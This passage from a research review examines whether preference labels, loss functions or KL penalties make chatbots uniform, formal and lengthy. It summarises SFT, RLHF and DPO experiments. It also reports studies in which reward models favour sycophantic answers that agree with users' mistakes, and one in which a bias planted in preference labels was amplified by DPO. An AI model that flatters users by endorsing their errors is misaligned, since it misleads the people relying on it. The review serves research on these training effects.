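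For each pair, they trained one model towards each side, then tested both on questions that weren't in the training data. Averaging the two results cancels out the model's starting preferences, so the average begins at 50%. They used SFT on Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini, RLHF on Llama 3.1, and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini.

The experiment measured default collapse and steerability. Default collapse is the share of questions on which the model favours the trained side when the prompt doesn't request a side. Steerability is the share on which it can take whichever side it is told to take. A model can have a strong default and still be fully steerable, just as a chatbot might normally write stories about lighthouse keepers but write a good heist story when asked.

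#### SFT made the models hard to steer

After SFT, Llama 3.1 favoured the trained side by default on 100% of the test questions, which isn't surprising, since every example took that side. Its steerability also fell from 88% to 0.9%, even though no example showed the model refusing an instruction.

After SFT, the model could recognise which answer matched which value on only 11% of questions, down from 76%. Dierking and colleagues then trained it only to match answers with values. Its steerability rose to 95%, though it still favoured the trained side by default on 90% of questions. So SFT hadn't permanently erased the other side, although the recovery may be partly due to the matching questions being worded like the steering instructions.

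The damage was much smaller when the model answered in its own words. A judge model rated how far each answer leaned towards the requested side, from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. When asked for the side that training opposed, the model scored 6.28 before training, 5.94 after 48 training steps and 5.12 at the end. Its answers still leaned towards the requested side on average, even though it almost never chose that side in the multiple-choice test.

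A repeat of the SFT experiment used survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagree. The default again collapsed, to 93%, but steerability fell only from 46% to 31%, partly because it was low to begin with.

#### Changing the labels and the penalty together

The RLHF experiment is the most useful for separating causes, because it varied the labels and the penalty at the same time. Dierking and colleagues trained some reward models on labels that always favoured the same side. For others, they flipped the labels on a random 25% or 45% of the questions. They then trained chat models with eight different penalties. (Their paper uses β for the reciprocal of the penalty's weight, so a large β there means a weak penalty. The figures here use the weight itself.)

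The table shows how often the reward model and the finished chat model favoured the trained side on test questions. The reward-model column averages the figures reported for the separate value pairs.

| Labels for the trained side | Reward model | Chat model, β = 0.2 | Chat model, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 52% | 92% |
| 75% | 96% | 58% | 93% |
| 55% | 66% | 47% | 70% |

The effects of the labels and the penalty depended on each other, so neither has a fixed share of the total effect. Changing the labels from 55% to 100% added 5 percentage points under the heavier penalty and 22 under the lighter one. Weakening the penalty added 23 points with the 55% labels and 40 with the unanimous ones.

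The reward-model column explains why unanimous labels and 75% labels gave almost the same result. If 75% of labels favour individualist answers, a good reward model should score those answers higher every time, so a rise from 75% to 96% isn't an exaggeration by itself. Whether the reward model exaggerates the preference depends on the size of the gap between scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 75% majority corresponds to a gap of ln 3, or about 1.10, but the typical gaps here were only 0.03 to 0.26, probably because the reward models had trained for just six or seven steps.

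At β = 0.001, the size of the gap barely matters. Even a gap of 0.01, typical of the 55% labels, multiplies the odds by e^10, or about 22,000. The chat model therefore mostly gave whichever answer the reward model ranked first, and the 70% in the last row is close to the reward model's 66%. The small gaps also made β = 0.2 a heavier penalty here than it would be with larger rewards, so the same β may not be an equally heavy penalty in another study.

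#### How far to trust it

Dierking and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences in the table could be chance. They also compared the probabilities of the letters A and B, which is a problem because the models trained on unanimous labels gave those two letters only 41% of the probability on average at both settings in the table. Comparing the full sentences instead gives 58% and 97% for the unanimous labels, so the effect of the penalty doesn't depend on using the letters.

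The penalty's effect on steerability is less clear. In the multiple-choice test, steerability fell faster with weaker penalties. In free writing, the model with the stronger penalty (β = 0.1) ended with a lower steering score than the model with the weaker one (β = 0.001), at 4.31 versus 5.38. But a third of the β = 0.001 model's written answers were unusable, which makes its score less reliable.

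DPO on GPT-4.1 mini caused a nearly complete default collapse at every penalty strength (β), but steerability stayed above 80% with β = 2 and fell below 25% with β = 0.05. Measuring only the default would have suggested that the penalty didn't matter. The experiments used DPO and RLHF on different models, so the results can't show which method does more damage.

The biggest limitation for this question is the task. Picking one of two values is a kind of uniformity, but it is very different from writing a varied set of stories, and the task doesn't measure formality or length.

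### Other experiments that change part of the recipe

Ferrara and colleagues tested a bias that they had planted in a preference dataset. They ended each answer with a made-up name and simulated 60 labellers, most of whom favoured certain names. They first balanced the names in the example answers so that the SFT model used each group of names about equally often. Any preference in the final model therefore had to come from the training after SFT.

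One group of names, those common among Black Americans, won about two-thirds of the comparisons between otherwise identical answers. After DPO, the smaller of the two main models gave those names 99% of the probability. DPO amplified the preference strongly, but less than the exact solution predicts. With β = 0.1, the odds should have been about 1,100 to 1, but they were about 110 to 1.

The corrected loss, which estimates the labellers' bias separately, reduced the figure from 99% to 61% with the same labels. The bias came from the labels, but changing the loss kept most of it out of the model, so there is no single right answer to whether the labels or the loss caused the 99%.

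Several studies varied either the data or the loss. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) compared DPO with new losses on the HH-RLHF labels, using 25 answers to each prompt. The new losses gave more varied answers on all three measures, including one that adjusts for length. This is good evidence that the loss affects variety when the labels stay the same, but it doesn't show whether different labels would have changed the result.

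*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared preference datasets using only DPO and found that the choice of data affects benchmark scores. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared the two algorithms and also varied the preference data, reward model, starting model and prompts for PPO. It was designed to find the best training practices, not to explain chatbots' style.

#### Predicting the direction from the reward

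Research on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false beliefs, includes a test that takes fewer resources. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that earlier studies often left it unclear whether the reward, the algorithm or a combination of the two was responsible. They wrote prompts containing a user's mistake and, for each prompt, sampled 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts.

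They then had a chat model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the model more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others, so the effect of this selection method depended on the reward.

Researchers could do this with formal and casual answers. Suppose a share p of the reference model's answers is formal, and formal answers score higher by an average of g. For light optimisation, the share of formal answers changes by about

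p(1 − p) × g/β

With g = 0.1 and β = 1, the share of formal answers rises by about 2.5 percentage points if half are formal before preference training. If SFT has already made 99% of them formal, the share rises by only 0.1 points, because few casual answers are left to replace. Researchers who looked only at preference training might then conclude that the reward did not favor formality.

This test is less useful under strong optimisation, when a few answers with extremely high scores can reverse the direction. It also can't detect uniformity directly, because uniformity, unlike length or formality, can only be measured by comparing answers.

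### What could spoil the results

Comparing released models won't separate the causes. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found large differences between companies in how often their models use em dashes, and argues that RLHF determines how strong the habit becomes. But it acknowledges that the companies also differ in their training data, example answers, tokenizers and default instructions. Any of these could produce the same differences.

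The prompt can distort comparisons with the base model even when the checkpoints are matched, as it did in the tests of informal style. Researchers would therefore need to try several prompt formats.

Sampling temperature is a smaller worry, at least for the large drops in variety. Karouzos and colleagues found that sampling the Olmo 3 base model at the chat models' temperature, instead of its recommended one, reduced the variety of its answers by 11%, whereas Think's SFT stage reduced it by 62%. A difference of 11% could still hide the smaller effects of DPO or be mistaken for them.

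They also found that a task's average answer length didn't predict how varied its answers were. Answers to school mathematics problems and to TruthfulQA questions both averaged about 140 words, but the TruthfulQA answers were twice as varied. Length could still affect variety within a single task. For example, making every story twice as long could change the stories' similarity scores.

AI judges' biases affect the results. When Ferrara and colleagues used an AI judge to compare training methods on their 8-billion-parameter models, its ranking almost exactly matched the ranking by answer length. If the same sort of model provides the labels and grades the results, any bias it has toward long answers will make longer answers look like an improvement. Researchers can count words and contractions without a judge, but they need people to assess whether the longer answers are more useful.

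#### Shared synthetic data

Training models on each other's output may be the hardest problem to fix. In Olmo 3's post-training data, about three-quarters of the stories that Hamilton and Mimno found derive from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Only 2.6% of the WildChat stories contained one of the overused words, such as "Elias" or "lighthouse", compared with 13.8% of those from UltraFeedback and 20.4% of those from a set of exercises on following several instructions at once. If several companies use the same collections, their models' similar habits aren't independent evidence about RLHF.

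Hamilton and Mimno counted the words in 3,053 stories in the training data and concluded that the words' frequency couldn't explain the lighthouse habit. They didn't retrain the model without those stories. Mozo Quesada and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe this work as tracing the habit to the stories. Removing the stories and repeating the training would be a much stronger test. If Elias still appeared in the model's stories, the habit would have to come from somewhere else.

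A factorial experiment would need to control who writes its example answers. If one set comes from a chatbot and another from people, they will differ in tone, length and accuracy as well as variety. A better comparison would use the same writers for both sets and vary only how many different answers each prompt gets.

### The missing experiments

No published study seems to have trained a model for each of the 16 combinations. One reason is that full chat training takes far more computing power than two-option questions. But Dierking and colleagues trained 288 models with RLHF, so a study with many small models is possible.

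The research on length comes closest to a complete set of experiments. Singhal and colleagues balanced the labels, replaced the reward model with a formula and changed the KL penalty, mostly one at a time. They didn't vary the example answers, and they didn't measure formality or how much a model's answers to the same prompt differed.

The gaps for the other two symptoms are larger. No study appears to have:

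- trained chat models on labels from matched formal and casual answers, which would show whether labellers' taste makes the models formal
- compared a learned reward with the known reward behind its labels while measuring variety and formality
- crossed typicality bias in the labels with the weight of the penalty for full-length answers
- varied the example answers and the preference labels independently and measured all three symptoms.

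Researchers could start on the last of these with little compute by using Olmo 3. Its developers have published the SFT versions of Think and Instruct, along with the preference pairs for each. DPO removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, but the two models were trained on different SFT examples and different preference pairs. Researchers could train each SFT model separately on each set of pairs, which would take four DPO runs, including two that the developers have already done. If Instruct's pairs also removed a lot of variety from Think, the pairs would be the likelier cause. If Think lost little with either set, and Instruct lost a lot with both, the difference would come from what the models had learned before DPO.
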